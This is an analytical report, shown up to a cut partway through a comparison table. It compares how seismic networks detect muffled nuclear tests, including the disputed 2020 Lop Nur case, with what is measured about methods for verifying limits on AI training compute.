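With a decoupling factor of 70, a one-kiloton explosion would register at about magnitude 2.6, too weak for the IMS to detect reliably in almost any region. The National Academy of Sciences in 2002 and the National Research Council in 2012 accepted that such a test might escape seismic detection. They doubted that a state could count on hiding anything much larger, because many things besides the seismic signal could go wrong. Critics reply that smaller tests are worth hiding too. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a muffled test on 22 June 2020, which gave the two sides a specific case to consider.

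### What could give a test away

The Academy considered it implausible that a state could hide a test of 7 kilotons, the figure obtained by multiplying a detection threshold of 100 tons by a decoupling factor of 70. It reasoned that the state would have to overcome many other obstacles at the same time. It listed ten questions that anyone planning such a test would have to answer about the site, the digging, the physics of the explosion, the radioactive gas and the silence of everyone involved.

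Digging the cavity alone would be a large project. A one-kiloton explosion would need a cavity with a radius of about 25 metres and a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres. In hard rock, the state would have to remove roughly 175,000 tons of material, or 7,000 lorry loads of 25 tons each, without being detected by satellite. The Academy acknowledged that techniques exist for hiding excavated material.

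Salt is easier to remove, because engineers can dissolve it with water and pump out the brine. But the Council pointed out that few places have suitable salt domes, and that Russia lost access to many of them when Kazakhstan became independent. The Council expected intelligence services to notice such work at the remaining sites. Monitors also know where past nuclear explosions left cavities in salt, and could watch them closely.

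The state would then have to contain the high-pressure gas, which in a one-kiloton test would press on about 8,000 square metres of cavity wall. Good muffling makes leaks more likely. The Council expected fully decoupled explosions in hard rock to leak through existing cracks, since they would not deform the rock permanently. Elongated cavities are easier to build than spherical ones, but they have more wall area for the same volume, and some of it is closer to the device.

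A leak of radioactive material could prove that an explosion was nuclear, which a seismogram alone cannot do. North Korea's tests seldom provided such proof, but they are a poor guide to leaks from a pressurised cavity because the devices were apparently tamped, meaning packed closely in rock.

The tester must also predict the yield. A device that yields more than planned will overdrive its cavity, so the signal grows because the explosion is larger and the cavity muffles it less. Such predictions can be badly wrong. In 1957 an American safety test called Coulomb-C unexpectedly yielded 500 tons, according to Rodgers and Bermudez in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

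Published thresholds also overstate the size of test that a state could expect to hide. A test at the usual 90 percent detection threshold has only a 10 percent chance of going undetected. The Council assumed that a cheating state would want a 90 percent chance. In Asia, Europe and North Africa, it would then have to stay below magnitude 3.0 instead of 3.4. For a tamped explosion in hard rock, this lowers the yield limit from 90 tons to about 35 tons.

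Developing a weapon normally takes several tests, and each one adds to the risk of detection. With a 90 percent chance of escaping detection each time, a state has an 81 percent chance of escaping twice and a 73 percent chance of escaping three times. This calculation treats the tests as independent, but tests at the same site would tend to escape detection or be caught together, because rock that muffled the first explosion well would probably muffle the next one too. But monitors who found one test could use its recording as a template to search for the others. The Council also accepted that a single test might be enough for some purposes, such as checking a repair to an existing warhead.

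The Academy's ten questions make success look unlikely. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of turning out well, the chance that all ten did would be 35 percent. The Academy did not make this calculation. It would overstate the risk at the moment of firing, because the state would already know whether it had found a site and built a cavity. The state would still be uncertain about the yield, the muffling, whether gas would escape and whether anyone had noticed the preparations.

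### How large a test a state might hide

The two studies reached similar conclusions.

| Study | Place | Largest test a state might hide |
|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | Anywhere, with a fully working IMS | 1 to 2 kilotons |
| National Research Council, 2012 | Worldwide | Less than a few kilotons |
| National Research Council, 2012 | Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America | Less than 1 kiloton |
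| National Research Council, 2012 | Well-monitored locations | A few hundred tons at most |
| National Research Council, 2012 | Novaya Zemlya, in hard rock | 200 tons at most |

The Council's figures for the northern continents include stations outside the IMS. With the IMS alone, a state that wanted a 90 percent chance of escaping detection could test up to 2.5 kilotons in salt, or 0.7 to 1.4 kilotons in hard rock. These yields are 35 tons multiplied by 70 for salt and by 20 to 40 for hard rock. Where regional stations are close enough to lower the detection limit to magnitude 2.2, the yields fall to 0.4 kilotons in salt and 0.1 to 0.2 kilotons in hard rock, a bigger difference than the type of rock makes.

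The Council warned readers not to treat these numbers as practical limits, partly because nobody has achieved a factor of 70 with an explosion as large as a kiloton. The Academy also relied on judgement when it reduced the figure from 7 kilotons to 1 or 2, and it acknowledged that monitoring experts had not agreed on the maximum yield a state could hide. Seismologists can check a detection threshold against thousands of earthquakes, but they have no comparable record of attempts at secret testing.

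The other method that both studies took seriously is to fire the device among the blasts of a working mine. A mine blast is a sequence of small charges, which produces weaker seismic waves than a single charge of the same total size. To stay hidden, a tamped nuclear explosion could have at most about 10 percent of the mine blast's yield. The Council put the practical limit at 10 to 50 tons. A large single charge could hide more, but such charges are so rare that they would attract suspicion. Hiding a kiloton would require a cavity as well as a mine blast.

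### Why critics are not convinced

In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. One reason was doubt that a ban could be verified in China and Russia, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the German foreign-policy institute SWP.

Critics can point out that the IMS was never meant to catch muffled tests of this size. According to SWP, the seismic stations were supposed to detect tests above one kiloton unambiguously. Kitov writes that the network's threshold is too high to catch weapon-sized explosions in cavities. The two Academies studies largely agree for tests below a kiloton. To narrow the gap, they relied on regional stations outside the IMS, satellites and intelligence, whose performance outsiders cannot fully check.

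The two sides differ more over the value of small tests. SWP argues that a test of a few hundred tons could help China check its computer models and develop tactical warheads below one kiloton. China has more to learn from each new test because it has conducted only 45, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, and recorded them with worse instruments. Rodgers and Bermudez add that China might want smaller warheads so that one missile could carry several.

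The Council also thought Russia could use small tests to modernise its arsenal or even develop new low-yield weapons, but was unsure how China would use them. It concluded that no such test would force the United States to resume testing, and that developing more advanced weapons would require several multi-kiloton explosions, which the IMS would probably detect. This conclusion concerns American security and does not address the objection that the treaty bans explosions of any size and monitors cannot enforce the ban at the lowest yields.

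A state does not need a cavity to hide the smallest explosions. Hydronuclear tests release nuclear energy equivalent to no more than 2 kilograms of TNT by the American definition and 100 kilograms by the Russian one. A state could contain such a test in a strong vessel, and distant sensors would probably record nothing. A Russian catalogue lists 85 Soviet hydronuclear experiments at Semipalatinsk between 1958 and 1989. The Council could not identify any significant advantage from testing below one ton, although it thought such tests might somewhat benefit Russia.

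### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and prepared for others with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He said that China had used decoupling to hide its activities, and that one test had taken place on 22 June 2020. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* quotes the speech.

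The CTBTO replied the same day. Floyd said the IMS had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, he put the time at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude at about 2.75. PS23, an IMS station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, recorded the signal. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Yeaw considered the data inconsistent with an earthquake or mine blasts and saw very little possibility that it was anything but "a singular explosion".

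Yeaw did not give a yield. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that he also declined to say whether the United States had evidence beyond the public seismic data. China has consistently denied the accusation and calls it a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

Floyd then confirmed in a second statement that the IMS had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart, and gave their approximate locations. The events were too small for the CTBTO to determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. This is compatible with his first statement, because a network can record a signal without identifying it as a nuclear test. But anyone who read only the first statement could easily have concluded that the stations had recorded nothing.

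### One station and two signals

Ben Dando, who heads seismology and verification at NORSAR, told Brumfiel that the relative strength of different waves was consistent with an explosion. He added that the signal was weak and only one station had recorded it, so it could still have been a natural event. He thought nobody could confirm or rule out a nuclear test on this evidence.

Having data from only one station makes it much harder to locate an event. It also makes it much harder to compare the event's P-waves with its S-waves, because the rock along a single path can distort the ratio. The analysis of the alleged North Korean test of 2010 left some questions open even though it drew on several stations.

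Seismologists can distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests near Lop Nur much better when the signal is strong. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examines a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site, whose signal was about 110 times as strong as that of a magnitude 2.75 event. Stations across central Asia recorded it, and its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests.

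It is unclear why no other IMS station contributed, though the event may have been too small. According to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. Floyd did not say in his statements whether Chinese stations were sending data on 22 June.

Interpretations of the second signal conflict. SWP suggests that the first signal came from an explosion and the second from the collapse of the cavity it created. It also treats the double signal as evidence against an earthquake or an ordinary mine blast. Yeaw spoke of one explosion. Two small earthquakes could also occur 12 seconds apart.

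The published locations are about 59 kilometres apart, which does not fit the collapse explanation well. However, locations based on such weak signals may be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the events could still have happened at the same place. A collapse would also suggest that the explosion had damaged the rock, whereas full decoupling requires the rock to remain elastic. If the cavity did collapse, the explosion was probably less well muffled than SWP assumes, and its yield would have been smaller.

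### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

The yield depends on the formula and on how well the cavity muffled the explosion. With the Council's formula for regions where waves travel well, mb = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y, a tamped explosion of magnitude 2.75 gives:

log₁₀ Y = 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.70, so Y ≈ 0.020 kilotons, or 20 tons

If a cavity made the signal 40 times smaller, the same device would have registered 1.60 units higher when tamped, at magnitude 4.35:

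log₁₀ Y = 4.35 − 4.45 = −0.10, so Y ≈ 0.8 kilotons, or 800 tons

The next table repeats the calculation for other decoupling factors. It also uses the Council's formula for regions where waves travel poorly, mb = 4.05 + log₁₀ Y, and the Semipalatinsk formula, which has a slope of 0.75.

| Decoupling factor | Waves travel well | Waves travel poorly | Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (tamped) | 20 tons | 50 tons | 5 tons |
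| 20 | 400 tons | 1,000 tons | 290 tons |
| 40 | 800 tons | 2,000 tons | 740 tons |
| 70 | 1,400 tons | 3,500 tons | 1,560 tons |

The results run from 5 tons to 3.5 kilotons, a range of more than 600 to one. Waves appear to travel well from the area around the Chinese test site, so the first column is the most plausible. If the explosion took place in hard rock, the Council's factors of 20 to 40 give 400 to 800 tons.

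Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area geologically suited to decoupling because Lop Nur is a salt lake. In salt, a decoupling factor of 70 would imply a yield of about 1.4 kilotons. But salt from a lake lies in layers, and the Council considered layered salt more likely to leak than a salt dome.

The magnitude is also uncertain. The usual scatter between stations, about 0.35 units, is alone enough to widen the range for hard rock to about 180 tons to 1.8 kilotons. Yeaw's magnitude may also be on a different scale from the one used in the formulas, and the small North Korean aftershocks showed how much this can matter.

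Published estimates fall within these ranges. Dando suggested tens of tons for a tamped explosion, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton for one in a large cavity. SWP multiplies 10 tons, a figure it attributes to the State Department, by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons.

SWP then argues that such a high yield points to a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is high only if the signal came from a muffled explosion, which is the point in dispute. Without that assumption, the signal corresponds to 10 or 20 tons, similar to the American chemical explosion in Nevada in 2023, which was equivalent to 16.3 tons. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive, although it thinks Germany should take the possibility of a Chinese test seriously.

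The agreement with DiNanno's "hundreds of tons" is also weak support. He was describing tests China had prepared for and gave no yield for this one, and the calculation could fit almost any yield from a few tons to a few kilotons. The American experiment of September 2026 may help narrow the range. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment directly to the suspicions about China.

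### The search for other traces

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant activity or change. They considered the result inconclusive, since China could have tested elsewhere on the large site or left no visible trace.

A cavity for a test of 400 to 800 tons would have a volume of about 26,000 to 52,000 cubic metres, if volume is proportional to yield. The dates of the images also limit the comparison, because workers could have finished digging the cavity before March, and both images would then look the same. SWP cites later images that show new tunnels, roads and explosives storage at Lop Nur between 2020 and 2024. These indicate that the site is active, but the American and Russian test sites have seen similar construction.

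Rodgers and Bermudez also searched several earthquake databases and found no event at the test site on 22 June. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, at 18:38 local time.

In a March 2026 study, Kitov searched the IMS recordings themselves. The Reviewed Event Bulletin listed only one event in his search area that day. It had a magnitude of 3.87 and occurred at 10:38 Greenwich Mean Time, which matches the time of the event Rodgers and Bermudez had found. Kitov considered it too strong to be the alleged test, and it came 80 minutes after the time Yeaw gave.

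Kitov then used waveform matching to look for weaker events. He used 76 past events as templates and searched data from 21 to 23 June, because he did not know the exact time of the alleged test. The program found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industrial activity. No analyst had reviewed the 30 events, and Kitov did not identify any as the alleged test.

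Kitov's search could easily have missed a muffled test. At regional distances, a template works only within a few kilometres of the original event, but Kitov selected his templates from a grid with points well over 100 kilometres (1.5 degrees) apart. A test with no suitable earlier event nearby would not have matched any template. A search around 09:18 using recordings of China's past nuclear tests as templates would be more informative.

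### How the event compares with the estimates

At magnitude 2.75, the event was 0.65 units below the Council's published 90 percent threshold of 3.4 for Asia, so its signal was about 4.5 times weaker than one at the threshold. It was also smaller than magnitude 3.0, at which the Council estimated that a tester had a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. Based on these estimates, the event would probably be missing from the bulletin, and it was.

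For the same reason, its absence is very weak evidence that China did not test. In the earlier example of ten identical stations, an event half a unit below the threshold had a 2 percent chance of detection at three or more stations. If the same chance applied here, the bulletin would list nothing in 98 percent of cases with a muffled test and in 100 percent of cases without one. An empty bulletin would therefore lower the odds of a test by only 2 percent.

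The case raises more doubt about the Council's estimate for regional networks. The Council expected open stations that are close enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a magnitude 2.8 event. Rodgers and Bermudez found no matching event in the databases they searched. The event may have been smaller than estimated, open networks may have covered Lop Nur less well in 2020 than the Council assumed, or the databases may omit events that only one or two stations recorded. SWP says national monitoring stations also recorded the event but does not name them.

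Kitov's study also indicates that the bulletin is less complete in this region than the threshold map suggests. He examined more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025 and estimated that the bulletin was complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. The many stations missing in the early years may explain part of the gap. Magnitude 4.0 corresponds to about 350 or 890 tons, depending on which of the Council's two formulas is used. The CTBTO's 500-ton figure lies between these values, so it may realistically describe routine monitoring in this region.

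The American accusation, even if correct, would not contradict the Academies' judgement either. The Council named Russia and China as the states most capable of hiding a test. A yield of 400 to 800 tons would be below the one-kiloton limit it gave for Asia, but at or above the "few hundred tons" it allowed for well-monitored locations. China would also not have hidden the test completely, since a station 720 kilometres away recorded a signal and the United States accused it publicly.

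An on-site inspection could provide stronger evidence. Once the treaty was in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection. The Academy expected them to approve one if the case against a "state of concern" was strong, but foresaw difficulties if the suspect was a major power. If a state refused an inspection despite strong evidence, the Academy thought other states would probably take the refusal as an admission.

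Much of the evidence from June 2020 would now be gone. Argon-37, the gas inspectors would most like to find, had gone through almost 60 half-lives by the time of the accusation. Longer-lived radioactive material would remain underground, but the two locations the CTBTO has published are too far apart for inspectors to know where to drill.

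## What is known about the detection power of AI verification methods

The dispute over Lop Nur concerned a recorded signal and published thresholds, but an agreement to limit AI would start with much less. Researchers have proposed many ways to verify such an agreement, but they have measured how well only a few of them detect violations, mostly in experiments on one to eight chips. The other published figures come from calculations or expert opinion.

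### What an agreement would have to verify

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) mentions several things an AI agreement could cover, including the properties of a training run, safety tests and their results, the uses of a finished system, and the computing power behind it. Several proposals would ban undeclared training runs above a set amount of computation, a rule simple enough to use as an example for every verification method.

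Training builds an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer questions. Both run on the same specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), so finding the chips does not show whether they are being used for training or inference.

The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a limit. The strictest would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the two most permissive those above 10²⁷, a thousand times more. Most of the examples below use a limit of 10²⁵.

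A state could break an AI agreement at a data centre that inspectors know about or at one they do not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats detecting each kind of violation as a separate goal. Verification has to achieve both, because a cheating state would choose the easier route.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: features built into the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They regard satellite images as a less robust supplement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers similar methods but gives more weight to inspections and chip tracking.

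| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Published evidence of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-based records | Readings and logs from the chip | The type of work it is doing | Measured on up to eight chips at a time |
| Power sensors | Current or energy that the chip draws | The type or amount of work | Measured on individual chips |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or leaving the site | Differences from the declared work | No detection rate |
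| Inspections and records | Chip counts, work logs, repeated calculations | Missing chips or unexplained hours | No detection rate |
| Satellites and energy data | Images, heat, electricity use | Possible data centres | One small test, plus estimates |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Testimony and secret information | Leads or direct evidence | Past cases, but no detection rate |

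### Readings from the chip

AI chips already measure their own power use, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second, to distinguish training from other work. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other computing, such as scientific simulations.

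A program learned from labelled examples and then classified new runs. It identified 98.9 percent of the AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. Its accuracy stayed above 90 percent when it learned from work on one type of data-centre chip and classified work on another. When AI training was disguised in a way missing from the examples, accuracy averaged 92 percent but fell to 43 percent in the hardest case.

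A false-alarm rate of 3 percent would be a problem in a large data centre. If 10,000 chips were all doing permitted work, a single check of each would produce about 300 false alarms. The verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

Rahman and Tajdari also assume that special hardware stops the operator, who controls the reporting software, from falsifying the readings. Engineers have yet to build that hardware. The 98.9 percent is therefore the classifier's detection rate on genuine readings, and no one has measured a rate for the whole layer against an operator who can falsify them.

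Baker and colleagues note that some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips. But they describe severe security problems, including suppliers that the verifier cannot trust, and expect that states may have to replace insecure chips.

### Sensors on the power supply

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching its own sensor to a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200 GPU in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

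Training is recognisable because the chip updates the model's weights after processing a batch of data, a step that inference lacks. The update changes the current in a characteristic way. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested training disguised as inference, and detection was weaker for some disguises than for others.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip, but his program learned only what idle time and declared inference look like and flagged anything else. The verifier therefore needs no examples of training and does not have to guess how an operator might disguise it.

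Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and reserved one day's recordings for the main test. That day included 188 complete episodes, each lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes, of training hidden within declared inference. The program detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

By the rule applied earlier to North Korea's six tests, 188 detections without a miss imply a detection probability of at least 98.4 percent. This is much stronger statistical evidence than six detections provide, but it applies only to conditions like those in the experiment. All the episodes used the same kind of disguise, on one chip, on one day. The model was also small, with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

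One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate well.

The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. If the recording is incomplete or corrupted by the operator, the program may raise constant false alarms or miss hidden training without any warning. Verifiers can catch some of these failures by running known training and checking whether it is flagged. In one comparison, a working monitor flagged all the known training, while a faulty one that had raised no false alarms flagged only 0.17 percent.

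In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying a chip's work from its power use would be difficult if a state was trying to hide the work. The 2026 experiments are more encouraging, at least for single chips and the disguises tested so far.

### How much computation a power meter can miss

Classifiers identify the type of work from patterns in the electrical current. A verifier could also use a power meter to estimate how much work a chip has done, since every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation could stay hidden despite such an estimate.

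The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies, for reasons that a meter cannot see. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, including honest work at its most energy-hungry. If the declared work actually used less, the difference could have powered hidden work. Ignoring the physical limit on how much work fits on the machine, the largest amount of hidden computation is:

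β = h × (r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + ΔE/(r_hidden × C)

Here C is the most operations of the declared type that the machine could perform in the period, h is the fraction of C that the declared work uses, and β is the hidden computation as a fraction of C. r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, such as cooling.

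Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine's capacity and each operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. If a hidden operation uses 0.8 units and the verifier knows the other energy use exactly, β is 0.5 × 0.4/0.8, or 0.25. The verifier could not use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to a quarter of the machine's capacity.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy ranges on Nvidia A100 GPUs and found a worst-case β of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the chip performs some types of operation faster than others. The figure is deliberately cautious because it combines the worst value of each quantity, and a real machine may not be able to reach them all at once. But a schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 0.41, so the true limit is also high.

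The verifier can reduce β by learning more about the declared work, for example by repeating it under known operating conditions. With all the restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, β fell to 0.059. This figure still assumes that nobody can tamper with the meter and that the declared work took place.

Suppose these fractions also applied to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, under a limit of 10²⁵ operations. In 30 days the chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out 3 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, three times the limit. In the most restricted case, it could not rule out 1.5 × 10²⁴, and a hidden run at that rate would need more than six months to reach the limit.

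These results are consistent with the classifiers' high detection rates, because the classifiers use rapid changes in the current, while Kimpson and colleagues used only the total energy. A verifier with a suitable sensor could use both.

### Network taps and secure enclosures

Chips in a large training run must exchange a lot of data, which a device on the network cables could record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design that covers every cable between a group of chips and the outside world. The device computes a hash of all data passing through it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.

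An auditor could later demand the original data, check them against the fingerprints and have a secure facility examine whether they match the declared work. This is meant to make smuggling out the results of an undeclared run infeasible. The method is a design and has no published detection rate. Baker and colleagues list the analysis as an open problem, because nobody can yet confirm from the data exchanged between chips that the chips did only the declared work.

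A more ambitious proposal places a secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that reveals tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a detailed plan for such devices, still listed the enclosure, the processor and the automatic checks as future projects.

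Scher and Thiergart also suggest making violations harder instead of detecting them. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would be enough for the text that inference produces but not for the data that a large training run exchanges. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology, though they base this on judgement rather than a test.

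### Inspectors and records

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that no one removes any. Inspectors could start this work without new technology, but governments may refuse the access it requires, and it shows only where the chips are.

To check how a data centre uses its chips, inspectors could require the operator to record every task and the chip-hours it took. They would repeat a sample of the tasks to confirm that the record was accurate, then add up the hours to see whether enough remained unexplained for a prohibited training run.

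If a fraction f of the entries is false and inspectors repeat n entries chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of entries were false, inspectors would have to repeat 299 entries to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false one. If repeating a false entry exposed it only half the time, their chance of catching the operator would fall to 78 percent. No one has published how often repeating a task exposes a false entry when the operator is trying to deceive, so this layer has no empirical detection rate.

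Inspectors would also need a computer that both sides trust, because repeating a task can reveal valuable models and data. Baker and colleagues list small trusted clusters among the things states still have to build. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may also have to monitor even fairly small sites, because several data centres can work together on one training run.

### Finding a hidden data centre

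Sensors and inspectors at a state's declared sites will not detect a model being trained at a secret site. The agreed limit determines how small a site the verifier must be able to find. The table assumes that each chip is equivalent to an H100 and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
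|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can mostly detect sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They base this on cooling equipment. A site of this size needs about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

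Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000-chip estimate has some empirical support from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that level, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis. The test did not involve anyone hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tried to conceal it.

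Electricity records have similar limits. Worldwide, between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Investigators could check that many individually. At 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, along with millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much power. Investigators would also need local electricity companies to cooperate, whereas satellites can observe a country without its permission.

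The research organisation Epoch AI runs the best-documented public search for AI data centres, combining satellite images, building permits and company statements, as described in its *Methodology*. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a known site in Nebraska, which its owner was not hiding, has 237 megawatts of computing power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on the visible cooling equipment.

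Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the sites that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. The project looks only for the largest sites, so this figure is not a detection rate. Epoch AI told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that it may miss obscure data centres, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

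Thermal images could show whether a site is operating. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas. The company says the image reveals activity in near real time (SatVu, 2025). This was a seller's demonstration at a known site, so it does not indicate how often such images would reveal an unknown one.

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment needed to produce them, so inspectors would have few factories to monitor. Monitoring those factories would help track new chips, but inspectors would still have to find the existing ones.

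Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic and estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

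Even that would leave a large gap of about 300,000 chips, or 1.5 percent of 20.2 million. If one state had them all and each matched an H100, it could reach 10²⁵ operations in less than a day and 10²⁷ in a little over three months. The 98.5 percent is also a modelled estimate that nobody has tested. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the team's work on secret projects as a best guess and reports that its members had different intuitions about the subject.

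### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People who work on a secret project could report it, and an intelligence agency could recruit them or intercept their messages. These sources could reveal a secret site or a false declaration at a known one. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple to introduce but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

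*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes precedents from other treaties, in which defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme and an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in 2002. The treaty banning biological weapons had no formal inspections that could have found the Soviet programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the power to inspect nuclear facilities, but it found Iran in violation only after the group's revelations.

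These successes do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many secret programmes have escaped exposure. Iran's programme began in the late 1990s or early 2000s, so it may have run for several years before it was exposed, but a training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips would take only about a month. Building the site would take longer and involve more people, so investigators would have a better chance of hearing about it before training began.

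### How soon the methods could be ready

Experts broadly agree that verification is possible in principle, but they disagree on how soon it could be ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, although more intrusive inspections could often substitute for missing technology. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) noted that the real-world effectiveness of some hardware methods was still unknown, and suggested combining methods to cover each other's weaknesses.

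*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, judged that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort. One such scheme would require new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that monitoring technology would take one to two years. These forecasts estimate when the equipment could exist, not how often it would catch a violation.

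Some designs are at a very early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a first outline of a complete system and invites readers to find flaws in the design before anyone tries to defeat it in a laboratory. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the chip-based and external monitoring layers until research makes substantial progress. They call for pilot programmes and for teams of experts who would try to cheat the system.

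## Which parts of the seismic method carry over to AI verification

Seismologists could estimate the IMS's capability in advance because every underground explosion produces a signal and because they had earthquakes to practise on, recordings of past nuclear tests, and more than a decade of joint trials. Outsiders could also check much of the data. AI verification has some of these advantages and could acquire others. The comparison in the table is inferred from evidence about the two fields and does not appear in this form in any of the works named in this section.

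| Condition | In seismology | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical link between violation and signal | Underground explosions shake the rock | Exists for large data centres, which draw power and give off heat |
| Harmless events for calibration | About 50 located events a day | Exists: known data centres and permitted work on chips |
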